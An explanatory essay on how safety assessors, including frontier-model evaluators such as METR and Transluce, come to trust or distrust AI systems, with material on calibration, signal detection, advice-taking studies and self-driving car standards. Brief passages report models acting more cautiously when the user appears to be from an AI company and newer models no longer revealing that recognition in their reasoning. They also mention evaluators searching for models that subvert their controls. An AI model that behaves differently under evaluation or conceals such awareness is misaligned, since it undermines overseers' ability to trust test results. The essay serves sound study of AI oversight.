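# How safety assessors come to trust or distrust AI systems, and how their judgement can be calibrated

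## What safety assessors judge, and what calibrated trust means

Safety assessment is the work of deciding whether a system is safe enough for a stated use. An assessor is anyone whose job includes all or part of that decision, such as a regulator, an auditor, an independent evaluator, or a reviewer of the safety argument that a developer submits. Until recently, most systems under review were machines and programs whose designers had written down what each part should do. Assessors now also face learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include large language models and software that looks for tumours in scans.

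Nobody can tell from a learned system's design how it will behave, so an assessor's verdict depends heavily on what they believe about the test results, the developer and the system itself. An assessor can trust a system too much and approve something dangerous, or trust it too little and keep something useful from the people it would have helped. Psychologists and economists have studied both errors for decades, but mostly in people who had no safety decision to make, and it is an open question how well their findings predict what an assessor will do.

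### Who the assessors are

Product regulators have the longest experience. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether software that reads medical images can be sold, and aviation and vehicle authorities make similar decisions in their fields. In the European Union, certification bodies do much of the examining of medical devices. Governments authorise these mostly private organisations to check products against the law, and manufacturers pay them for the service.

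Financial auditors assess company accounts, not the safety of machines, but their firms now give them AI tools that flag unusual transactions or estimate the value of assets. Someone has to decide whether each tool is good enough and how much to rely on it. Auditors also spend their careers reading claims by managers who want a favourable verdict, which is close to what a safety reviewer does.

The newest group evaluates frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. These evaluators mostly work by agreement with the developer, although California and dozens of countries want to make audits compulsory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Their access has changed quickly. Apollo Research complained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers often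 got only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, worked under roughly those conditions, with ten business days of API access, for its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. It relied for most of its evidence on Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before publication.

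For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each already tried giving evaluators deeper access, which included their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. In the summer, autonomous agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders access close to an employee's.

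On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work on those terms. Six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require some redactions. It also pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

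In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the ground that it might speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the basis for METR's conclusions on trust. METR's reviews also differ in how much its staff saw. Two weeks before that assessment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's internal written report alone, under older terms that gave the company a veto, which it did not use.

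OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside organisations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for the others. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which seemed to Mowshowitz closer to contract work than to assessment.

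The fourth organisation, the nonprofit Transluce, gave the most detailed account of its conditions. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists six weeks of access to a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and some of the company's safety documents. OpenAI approves the staff, rules on each request for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI keeps internal. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It described the arrangement as "not comparable" to an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also complained about limited access in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the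 internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Closer access to a company can improve what assessors know but also bias what they are inclined to believe. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents and no people to ask can get nothing done. He also warned that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise their hosts.

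### Three tasks that share one word

An assessor's "trust in the AI" can refer to any of three tasks. The first is judging a system by using tests, records and inspection to work out how it will behave in use. The second is taking advice from an AI tool, such as one that summarises a long submission or searches it for gaps. The third is assessing a developer's argument, often presented as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this third task, the assessor has to decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which it may not do even if the conclusion is true.

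METR faced that situation in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument for it. Much of the problem was a survey of model use inside the company, which had a small sample and coarse questions, and in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

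One person can err in opposite directions on different tasks. Suppose a classifier that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays is up for approval. The standard requires it to find 90 of every 100 collapsed lungs. It would find 94 in the hospitals that plan to buy it, but the assessor does not know this. She attends a demonstration with twenty collapsed lungs, sees the classifier miss one that a trainee would have spotted, and decides that it probably falls below the standard. She distrusts the system too much, because a classifier that finds 94 percent of collapsed lungs will miss at least one of twenty about 71 percent of the time.

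The same assessor then reads the safety case, in which the developer confidently claims that the classifier works equally well on images from portable bedside machines. Only eleven images support the claim, but she accepts it. She then asks an AI assistant to search foreign incident reports for similar products. It finds nothing relevant, having missed three reports, and she does not check. She has trusted the developer and the assistant too much and the classifier too little. She may well reject a product that meets the standard, without ever raising the portable machines, which she should have asked about. A course that taught her to trust AI more would correct her excessive doubt about the classifier but worsen her overreliance on the assistant.

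### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers disagree on whether trust in a machine is a belief or a behaviour. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, treat it as the user's belief that a system will behave as expected in a situation with some risk and uncertainty. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, treats it as the act of relying on a system when one is vulnerable and has limited control over it.

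It helps assessors to distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an assessor's belief, justified or not, about how well a system will perform. Reliance is acting on the system's output or accepting the system. A hospital with no radiologist at night may rely on software it distrusts, and an inspector may think well of a product but still refuse it because a failure would kill people. Trustworthiness is how well the system will actually perform in the stated use, so a classifier can be trustworthy for adults and untrustworthy for infants.

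Liebherr and colleagues call trust calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. To measure the match one needs numbers, and probabilities supply them. Suppose an assessor gives each system a probability *q* of proving unsafe. She is well calibrated if, for every value *p* that she uses,

P(system proves unsafe | *q* = *p*) = *p*.

If an assessor gives each of 200 systems a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, about 10 of them should turn out to be unsafe. If 30 do, that would mean she trusts the systems too much, and if only one or two do, that would mean she trusts them too little.

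Calibration in this sense is a property of a series of judgements, not of a single verdict. Measuring it requires ground truth, the real outcome against which to check each judgement, but a system that an assessor rejects never goes into use, so its outcome is never observed. An assessor can also be well calibrated without being skilled at telling safe systems from unsafe ones. If 5 percent of all systems are unsafe, an assessor who gives every system a 5 percent chance of being unsafe is perfectly calibrated.

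An assessor's verdict also does not show how likely they think the system is to be unsafe. Two assessors may both put that probability at 5 percent, and one will accept the system while the other refuses because their acceptance thresholds differ. An acceptance threshold is the highest probability of being unsafe at which an assessor will still accept a system. Irlenbusch similarly points out that whether users adopt or accept a system does not show whether their reliance on it is calibrated, unless one also knows how good the system is.

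Three further terms come from experiments. Algorithm aversion means relying less on an algorithm than on a human of equal or lower accuracy, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it is labelled as coming from an algorithm. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong output, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Irlenbusch stresses that whether people show aversion or appreciation depends on the circumstances, and that the two are not opposite temperaments. Both are measured relative to a human adviser, whereas calibration is measured by how well belief matches fact, so someone who prefers an excellent algorithm to a colleague may still give it too little weight.

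### Why learned systems are hard to judge

An assessor can check an ordinary infusion pump's design against its written specification and test the pump at a few settings. Liebherr and colleagues note that learned systems usually come with little specification. This undermines their own definition of a trustworthy system as one that meets the user's requirements in every situation it is meant for. A manufacturer can specify that a classifier should find collapsed lungs, but it trained the classifier because it could not describe what a collapsed lung looks like in every possible image. The assessor therefore has a goal to check the classifier against, but no description of how it should behave in particular cases.

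An AI system's performance is also uneven across similar inputs. A pump that delivers the right dose at 10 and at 20 millilitres an hour will almost certainly deliver it at 15. A classifier may read two scans correctly but fail on a third because it came from a different scanner, even though a radiologist would see the same picture. Assessors can therefore infer less about similar cases from each test than engineers are used to.

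Liebherr and colleagues point out that a system's trustworthiness rises and falls over its life as it is repaired and altered and as its sensors age. Frontier models change quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the models as of 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

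Unlike a pump, a language model may behave differently depending on who appears to be using it. Krywko reports that in August 2026 researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, so an assessor is less likely to notice that a test has drawn out unusual behaviour.

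### Who stands in for assessors in experiments

Very few experiments have used safety assessors as participants. Regulators are few and busy, and their files are confidential. Most of the evidence comes from students and members of the public recruited online, with less on doctors, financial auditors and public officials. Hardly any of the tasks in the experiments that Irlenbusch surveys resemble deciding whether a product may be sold to the public. Participants typically disclose data, take or refuse advice, delegate a decision or state what they would pay.

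Irlenbusch reads laboratory and online results as evidence of how a mechanism works, with uncertain validity outside the laboratory. That caution applies even more to assessors, because they work under different conditions. A participant usually has minutes, a small payment at stake and nobody to answer to, whereas an assessor may have weeks, colleagues, a legal mandate and an assessment to sign. It is not obvious how these conditions affect judgement. Having to answer for a decision might make people weigh evidence more carefully, or make them refuse anything that could embarrass them later.

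Published reviews by METR and others show real assessors at work, but they are not experiments. They have no comparison group, and for most of their verdicts nobody yet knows whether the assessors were right. Studies of other groups can stand in for studies of assessors, depending on the task. Auditors are the closest match for reading an interested party's argument, and officials for how an institution shapes a decision. Studies of students who take advice on a screen are most relevant to how an assessor might use an AI tool, and much less relevant to how she would judge the system she is assessing. A pattern found in all three groups is a safer guide to assessors than a large effect in any one of them.

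## Setting the standard: when an assessor is too strict or too lenient

An assessor can make two kinds of mistake: accepting an unsafe system and rejecting a safe one. How strict she should be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *A* be the cost of accepting an unsafe system and *R* the cost of rejecting a safe one, both measured against making the right decision. If the system has a probability *p* of being unsafe, accepting it has an expected cost of *pA* and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. She should accept it when

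*pA* < (1 − *p*)*R*, or equivalently *p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*).

The fraction on the right is her acceptance threshold. If approving an unsafe system does 19 times as much harm as keeping a safe one out of use, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. If it does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 1 percent.

In practice, assessors often have options besides approving or rejecting a system, such as asking for more tests or approving it for a few hospitals first. More testing is worthwhile only if the results could move *p* across the threshold. Someone also has to set *A* and *R* by judging how many delayed diagnoses are as bad as one wrong approval, which can't be settled by testing.

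### Two reasons for rejecting a system

Suppose the evidence about an X-ray classifier supports a 2 percent probability that it is unsafe. One assessor agrees with that estimate, but sets her threshold at 1 percent because she thinks a wrong approval would be disastrous. Her colleague believes the probability is 10 percent and sets a threshold of 5 percent. Both reject the classifier, but only the colleague has overestimated the probability that it is unsafe.

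The two would respond to different arguments. If the colleague rechecked the evidence and corrected his estimate to 2 percent, he would accept the classifier. The first assessor's estimate is already correct, so she would change her verdict only if someone persuaded her that a wrong approval would do less harm than she thinks, or that a delay would do more.

Lenient assessors can differ in the same way. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 8 percent. One assessor may know this and still accept the system because patients have no alternative, so she has set her threshold at 10 percent. Another may have a threshold of 5 percent but accept the system because a polished demonstration convinced him that the risk was only 1 percent. An experimenter can tell them apart only by asking for probabilities as well as verdicts, or by watching each person make many decisions about cases with known answers.

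### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is a method for analysing an assessor's decisions to accept or reject many systems. It assumes that each system gives her an impression of danger, which is stronger on average for unsafe systems but varies enough that her impressions of safe and unsafe systems overlap. Her sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well she can tell the two groups apart. It is the distance between their average impressions, in standard deviations. Her criterion, *c*, is how strong an impression must be for her to reject a system.

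Suppose an agency gives an assessor 200 old cases, and she rejects 90 of the 100 unsafe systems and 40 of the 100 safe ones. If *Z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

*d*′ = *Z*(0.90) − *Z*(0.40) = 1.28 + 0.25 ≈ 1.53

*c* = −½ [*Z*(0.90) + *Z*(0.40)] = −½ (1.28 − 0.25) ≈ −0.51.

A negative *c* means she leans towards rejecting, because rejection is the positive response in this calculation. An assessor with the same sensitivity and no lean would reject about 78 of the unsafe systems and 22 of the safe ones.

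Her lean may or may not be a fault. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the same model and derives the best criterion from the payoffs. The best criterion also depends on the share of systems that are unsafe. If a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection, and 5 percent of the systems she assesses are unsafe, the two factors cancel out and the best *c* is zero, so she is too strict. If half of the systems are unsafe, the best *c* is about −1.9. She should then reject almost every unsafe system and nearly nine in ten safe ones, so she is much too lenient. A training exercise with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases could therefore make assessors too strict for an office that rarely sees an unsafe system.

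*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to people who oversee AI, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI overseers. In the second study, five language models checked another model's restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The overseers always had the evidence they needed, and they rejected at least 99 percent of the bad recommendations. Some also rejected more of the good ones when the other model gave a longer account of how carefully it had checked them. The most susceptible overseer's rate of wrong rejections rose from 58 to 96 percent, while two Anthropic models barely changed. Counting only missed errors would have made all five look excellent. People may react differently to a long account of checks, but an agency that uses a model as a reviewer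 should also measure its wrong rejections.

### Scoring probabilities and the use of advice

The Brier score measures how close an assessor's stated probabilities are to what happens. It is the average, over all systems, of the squared difference between her probability that a system is unsafe and the outcome (1 if it proves unsafe, 0 if it proves safe), so zero is perfect. Suppose 10 of 200 systems are unsafe. An assessor who gives every system a 5 percent chance of being unsafe is calibrated but unskilled, and she scores 0.0475. A colleague gives 50 percent to 20 systems, including all 10 unsafe ones, and 0 percent to the other 180. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he scores 0.025 because he is better at telling safe systems from unsafe ones.

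The Brier score does not reflect how much harm a mistake would do. Giving a 0 percent chance of being unsafe to a system that proves unsafe counts as heavily as giving 100 percent to one that proves safe. The score can also stay much the same when strictness changes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an example from a study of 290 British participants recruited online. They judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, and some had help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Those who saw its recommendations needed less evidence before they said that the theme was present, but neither their Brier scores nor their sensitivity differed significantly from those of people without AI. Participants who could explore the evidence with AI, but got no recommendation, needed roughly as much evidence as people who worked alone. Knowing more about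 the task improved sensitivity but did not affect how much evidence participants needed, so Benk and Miller suggest that experts are just as susceptible. However, none of the participants did this kind of task professionally, so the study is weak evidence about professionals.

When an assessor takes advice from an AI tool, she can go wrong by ignoring good advice or by following bad advice. Researchers therefore record her answer before and after she sees the advice, and they calculate two rates from the cases in which one of the two was right and the other wrong:

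- relative AI reliance: of the cases in which she was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to its answer
- relative self-reliance: of the cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer

Suppose an assessor and a tool disagree about 60 safety claims. The tool is right about 40 of them, and she switches to its answer on 30 of those, so her relative AI reliance is 75 percent. She is right about the other 20 but keeps her answer on only 8, so her relative self-reliance is 40 percent. Her overall switching rate, 42 out of 60, would not show that she has trouble resisting bad advice.

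He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used both rates in a study of 249 online participants who solved logic problems with AI advice. People who overestimated how many problems they had solved switched to correct advice 27 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for people who judged their own performance accurately. Yet the overestimators were no better at resisting wrong advice. People with many wrong final answers were more likely to count as overestimators, which weakens the comparison. The AI also gave wrong advice on only two of the six problems behind these figures, so each person's self-reliance rate is very rough.

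A trust questionnaire measures neither rate, because it records a general attitude and not what the person thought before the advice or who was right. It also does not predict very well whether people will follow advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI, so they accounted for about 18 percent of the variation. Raees and Papangelis warn in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that someone can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. They reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively, and 20 of these used novices.

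Combining the two rates into one score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate responses by 2 to 4 percentage points. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain isn't evidence that people had learned to tell right advice from wrong.

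Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object more fundamentally to the usual definition of over-reliance, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice, even when the odds favoured the advice. The definition can also give contradictory results. If a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on it too little, yet most of the loss may come from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead measure how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree, and compare this with what an ideally rational person would do. They then distinguish the loss caused by siding with the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by siding with it in the wrong cases. This resembles the distinction between criterion and sensitivity. Knowing the tool's overall accuracy could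 reduce the first kind of loss, but only a better look at individual cases would reduce the second.

### Safer than whom?

An assessor has to decide what "unsafe" means before estimating the probability that a system is unsafe. The assessor could compare the system with perfection, with the average human who does the job now, or with the best human. Self-driving cars have made this choice urgent. China will require them to be as safe as human drivers from July 2027 (The Straits Times, *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The first global rules, which a United Nations body adopted in June 2026, aim for "no unreasonable risk" (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026), a phrase that doesn't specify what the cars should be compared with.

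Members of the public want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China which accident risks, from frequent to very rare, they found acceptable. Some respondents considered human drivers and others considered self-driving cars. For the same share of people to accept the rate of deaths, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

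Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a similar ratio. Half of the respondents accepted one death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, but only about one per 450,000 from self-driving cars. The absolute numbers are not a suitable standard, because people evidently use roads that they call unacceptable. South Korea's actual death rate was more than eight times what half of the respondents would accept from human drivers.

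It is also unclear whether the ratio reflects a stricter standard or doubt about the stated safety. In two follow-up studies, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese and 273 South Korean students to imagine a taxi with the average safety of all human drivers. The students were less willing to accept the risk of the ride if the taxi drove itself. Their lower trust in its driving statistically accounted for the difference, but their greater fear did not. Perhaps they doubted that the car was as safe as stated, and so gave a higher *p* without necessarily applying a lower threshold. When another 120 South Koreans read that the taxi was five times as safe as the average driver, they accepted its risk about as readily as other students had accepted that of an average human driver. This could mean that people demand a fivefold advantage, or that they habitually discount safety claims about machines.

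American surveys show that much of the strictness is unrelated to machines. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a representative sample of 1,745 people how safe a ride-sharing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11 percent would accept a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. The typical respondent also believed that two thirds of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car. Respondents were apparently comparing the car with an idealised view of their own driving.

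In a later experiment, Shariff and colleagues asked 1,925 online workers how safe a human driver or a self-driving car would have to be compared with all American drivers. People demanded a human driver safer than 68 percent of the others and a self-driving car safer than 79 percent, so their standard was well above the median even for humans. Half of the participants first learned that most people overrate their own driving. This lowered their opinion of themselves and their demands on human drivers, but had no detectable effect on their demands on self-driving cars.

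Respondents in all of these surveys were considering hypothetical cars, and mostly whether they would ride in one. An assessor decides whether other people may use a system, and if the system is a car, her decision also affects pedestrians, who have no say in it. The surveys are therefore better evidence of the public pressure on an assessor than of how she would judge a system.

### Should machines face a stricter standard?

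The average driver is a poor benchmark for anyone who drives well, because the average includes drunk and exhausted people. A careful driver who switched to a self-driving car only as safe as that average would be in more danger. Human driving is also a low standard, with about 37,000 road deaths in the United States in 2018. A July 2026 report found that Waymo's robotaxis had done better, and a headline in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Archives* called the human standard "way-too-low".

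An average can also hide where a system fails. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, grants that a robotaxi may be safer than a human on an average road under normal conditions, but asks what it will do when conditions are unruly. Unlike a bad driver's faults, a fault in a learned system is present in every copy of it.

Small advantages are also hard to prove. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that it would take billions of miles of driving to establish how safe these cars are. The smaller the advantage a manufacturer has to show, the more miles it needs.

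The last argument for strictness is that early accidents could turn the public against the technology. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2017), in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, count overreaction to accidents among the main obstacles to adoption. Liu and colleagues warn that a lenient policy could backfire for this reason.

The main argument against strictness is that people die during the wait. Another RAND report, by Kalra and Groves in 2017, estimated that allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The cars would start saving lives sooner and improve faster with more time on real roads. A very strict standard may even prevent the cars from getting the experience they need to meet it. But the estimate depends on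 people using the cars. If only one in nine would ride in a car that was 10 percent safer, early approval would save far fewer lives than the model predicts.

Most of the arguments for strictness do not support a general rule that machines must be five times as safe as humans. Concern about unusual situations is a reason to set separate requirements for those situations. The acceptance threshold already accounts for thin evidence, so an assessor who also adds a large safety margin may count the same doubt twice. Suppose the best estimate is that a car is twice as safe as the average driver, with a 2 percent chance that it is actually more dangerous. If the assessor accepts up to a 5 percent chance that a car is unsafe, this car passes when "unsafe" means worse than the average driver. If "unsafe" means less than five times as safe as the average driver, the car is more than 99 percent likely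 to be unsafe (assuming that the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale). A 5 percent threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the assessor also states the comparator.

### Unequal blame

A regulator who approves a dangerous product can expect more blame than one who delays a good product, even if the delay kills more people. Investigators can trace a death back to a signed and dated approval, but usually nobody can identify the people who would have lived if a product had arrived sooner, because their deaths are spread among all those that would have happened anyway. Public attention is also uneven. Shariff and colleagues point out that the death a self-driving Uber caused in Arizona in 2018 received far more coverage than any of the tens of thousands of other American road deaths that year.

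People also react especially badly when something meant to protect them harms them. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) in which participants awarded higher punitive damages when a smoke alarm caused a fire than when a refrigerator did. Participants also accepted a 2 percent chance that a vaccine would not work, rather than 1 percent, to avoid a 0.01 percent chance that the vaccine itself would cause harm. These experiments were about products, but a safety regulator is also there to protect people, so an approval that leads to a death may well provoke the same anger.

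Blame can make an assessor stricter without changing what she believes. Suppose a wrong approval does 19 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, but blame leads her to count all the harm from a wrong approval and only a fifth of the harm from a wrong rejection. The highest risk she will accept falls from 5 percent to 0.2/19.2, or about 1 percent. She will reject the classifier with a 2 percent risk, like the cautious assessor described earlier, and training in calibration would not help because her estimate of the risk is already correct.

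Assessors can also face pressure to approve. Patients with a fatal disease know which drug they are waiting for and can blame whoever withholds it. A private certification body that depends on manufacturers' fees may lose a client if it refuses a product, so it has a reason to set its threshold too high. An agency can guard against pressure in either direction by fixing the comparator and the threshold before a review begins, and by having assessors record their probability separately from their verdict.

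## Starting attitudes towards AI among the public, officials and regulators

Two assessors who use the same comparator and acceptance threshold can still disagree about the same evidence because they started with different expectations. Suppose one assessor initially gives an X-ray classifier a 2 percent chance of being unsafe, and her colleague gives it 20 percent. They then read test results that are three times as likely to come from a safe classifier as from an unsafe one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the classifier is unsafe fall to a third. Her probability drops to about 0.7 percent and his to about 8 percent, so if the threshold is 5 percent, she accepts the classifier and he rejects it. If the results had been ten times as likely to come from a safe classifier, both would have accepted it, so starting attitudes matter most when the evidence is weak.

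Some starting attitudes are well founded. If one in five earlier classifiers of the same kind proved unsafe, an assessor can sensibly start with a 20 percent estimate that a new one is unsafe. An attitude based only on knowing that a machine does the job instead of a person is harder to defend. Psychologists can isolate that attitude by giving people identical advice and changing only its stated source.

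### The same advice under two labels

Researchers long took it for granted that people distrust algorithms. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl showed that statistical formulas often predicted better than human experts, and the experts he told about it were sceptical. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested the assumption with members of the public. Their participants made an estimate, saw some advice and then made a final estimate. The measure of how far the advice moved them was

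weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 pounds and settles on 152. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 9/20, or 0.45. It would have been 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a weight from a photograph, and all received the same advice: 163 pounds, the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound off the true weight. Some participants read that the advice came from other people, and the rest read that an algorithm had computed it from other people's estimates. Both descriptions were true. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. The algorithm label also made people more confident in their final answers.

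People also gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people in less mathematical tasks. When 215 people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, the weights were 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for other people. When 286 people predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger would find a possible date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, they expected human advice to carry more weight, which suggests that belief in widespread algorithm aversion was common among researchers who study it.

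People are less willing to rely on an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgement. In another experiment, 403 people were about to estimate how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Some chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's estimate or another participant's, and 88 percent chose the model. Others chose between the model's estimate and their own, and only 66 percent chose the model. An assessor deciding whether to accept an AI assistant's reading of a document is usually choosing between the AI's judgement and their own.

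People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. Logg and colleagues told a further 671 participants that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's from the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the human advice an average weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The most accurate weights would have been about 0.5 for one stranger's guess and close to 1 for the average of 314 guesses. Participants therefore gave both too little weight, and the shortfall was larger for the algorithm.

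The experiment closest to an assessor's position involved 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors. They and 301 members of the public guessed the weight in the photograph and made three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. The public again relied more on advice from the algorithm than on advice from people, while the professionals relied little on either. The two groups forecast about equally well with human advice, but the professionals did worse than the public with algorithmic advice because they ignored more of it.

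This is weak evidence that experts lose accuracy by resisting algorithms, because the accuracy comparison rests on three events. One was whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack in 2016. The advice gave this a 12 percent probability and it happened, so people who ignored the advice did well. The professionals were also older than the public sample, and 67 of the 70 were men. The finding that they discounted advice of every kind is firmer, and it suggests that calling a tool "AI" may do little to change how much an experienced assessor uses it.

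None of these participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake. The experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that made algorithm aversion widely known tested how people respond to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

### Capability and personal treatment

Other experiments have found that people prefer a human adviser even before the machine makes a mistake. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, tries to explain why results differ so much. It proposes that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and also think the task does not need personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each study's task, such as forecasting a product's sales or working out the period of a painting, on both points.

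The results are in units of *d*, the difference between the average response to AI and the average response to humans, divided by the standard deviation. People favoured AI by *d* = 0.27 where both conditions held, and favoured humans by *d* = 0.50 elsewhere. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person responding to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen person responding to a human about 58 percent of the time where both conditions held and 36 percent elsewhere. Co-author Jackson Lu points out in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that the failure of either condition is enough to produce aversion. For example, someone may think software diagnoses better than a doctor and still want the doctor, because they expect the doctor to treat them as an individual.

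Most of Logg and colleagues' tasks fit this account, since people expect a computer to be good with numbers and guessing a weight doesn't require personal attention. The dating experiment fits less well. The pattern also comes from comparing studies that differed in many other ways, so it does not show that changing how capable an AI seems would change people's preference by the same amount.

The first condition is a problem for an assessor because she is supposed to find out how capable the system is. If she favours an X-ray classifier because everyone says that AI is good at reading scans, she has assumed part of what she is supposed to find out. The second condition can also mislead her. Software that decides who gets a disability benefit will probably meet more initial resistance than software that looks for cracks in turbine blades, even if the two are equally reliable. That resistance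 is justified if the law entitles claimants to individual consideration, but then the objection should be in the written standard, where the developer can see it and respond.

People seem to view AI more favourably when asked about it than when they have to act on its output. *AI aversion or appreciation* reports more appreciation in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 results covering more than 119,000 people, makes a related distinction between accepting AI as a tool and accepting it as an agent that makes some decisions itself.

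An assessor can be either a user of AI or something closer to a bystander. When she uses an AI assistant to search a safety case, she has to decide whether to act on what it finds, so studies of behaviour are the better guide. When she judges the X-ray classifier, she is more like a bystander, because she will neither act on its advice nor be scanned as a patient. But unlike an ordinary bystander answering a survey, she has to give reasons for her opinion, and it can keep the product out of every hospital in the country. Studies of bystanders may therefore show how she first reacts but not what she does next.

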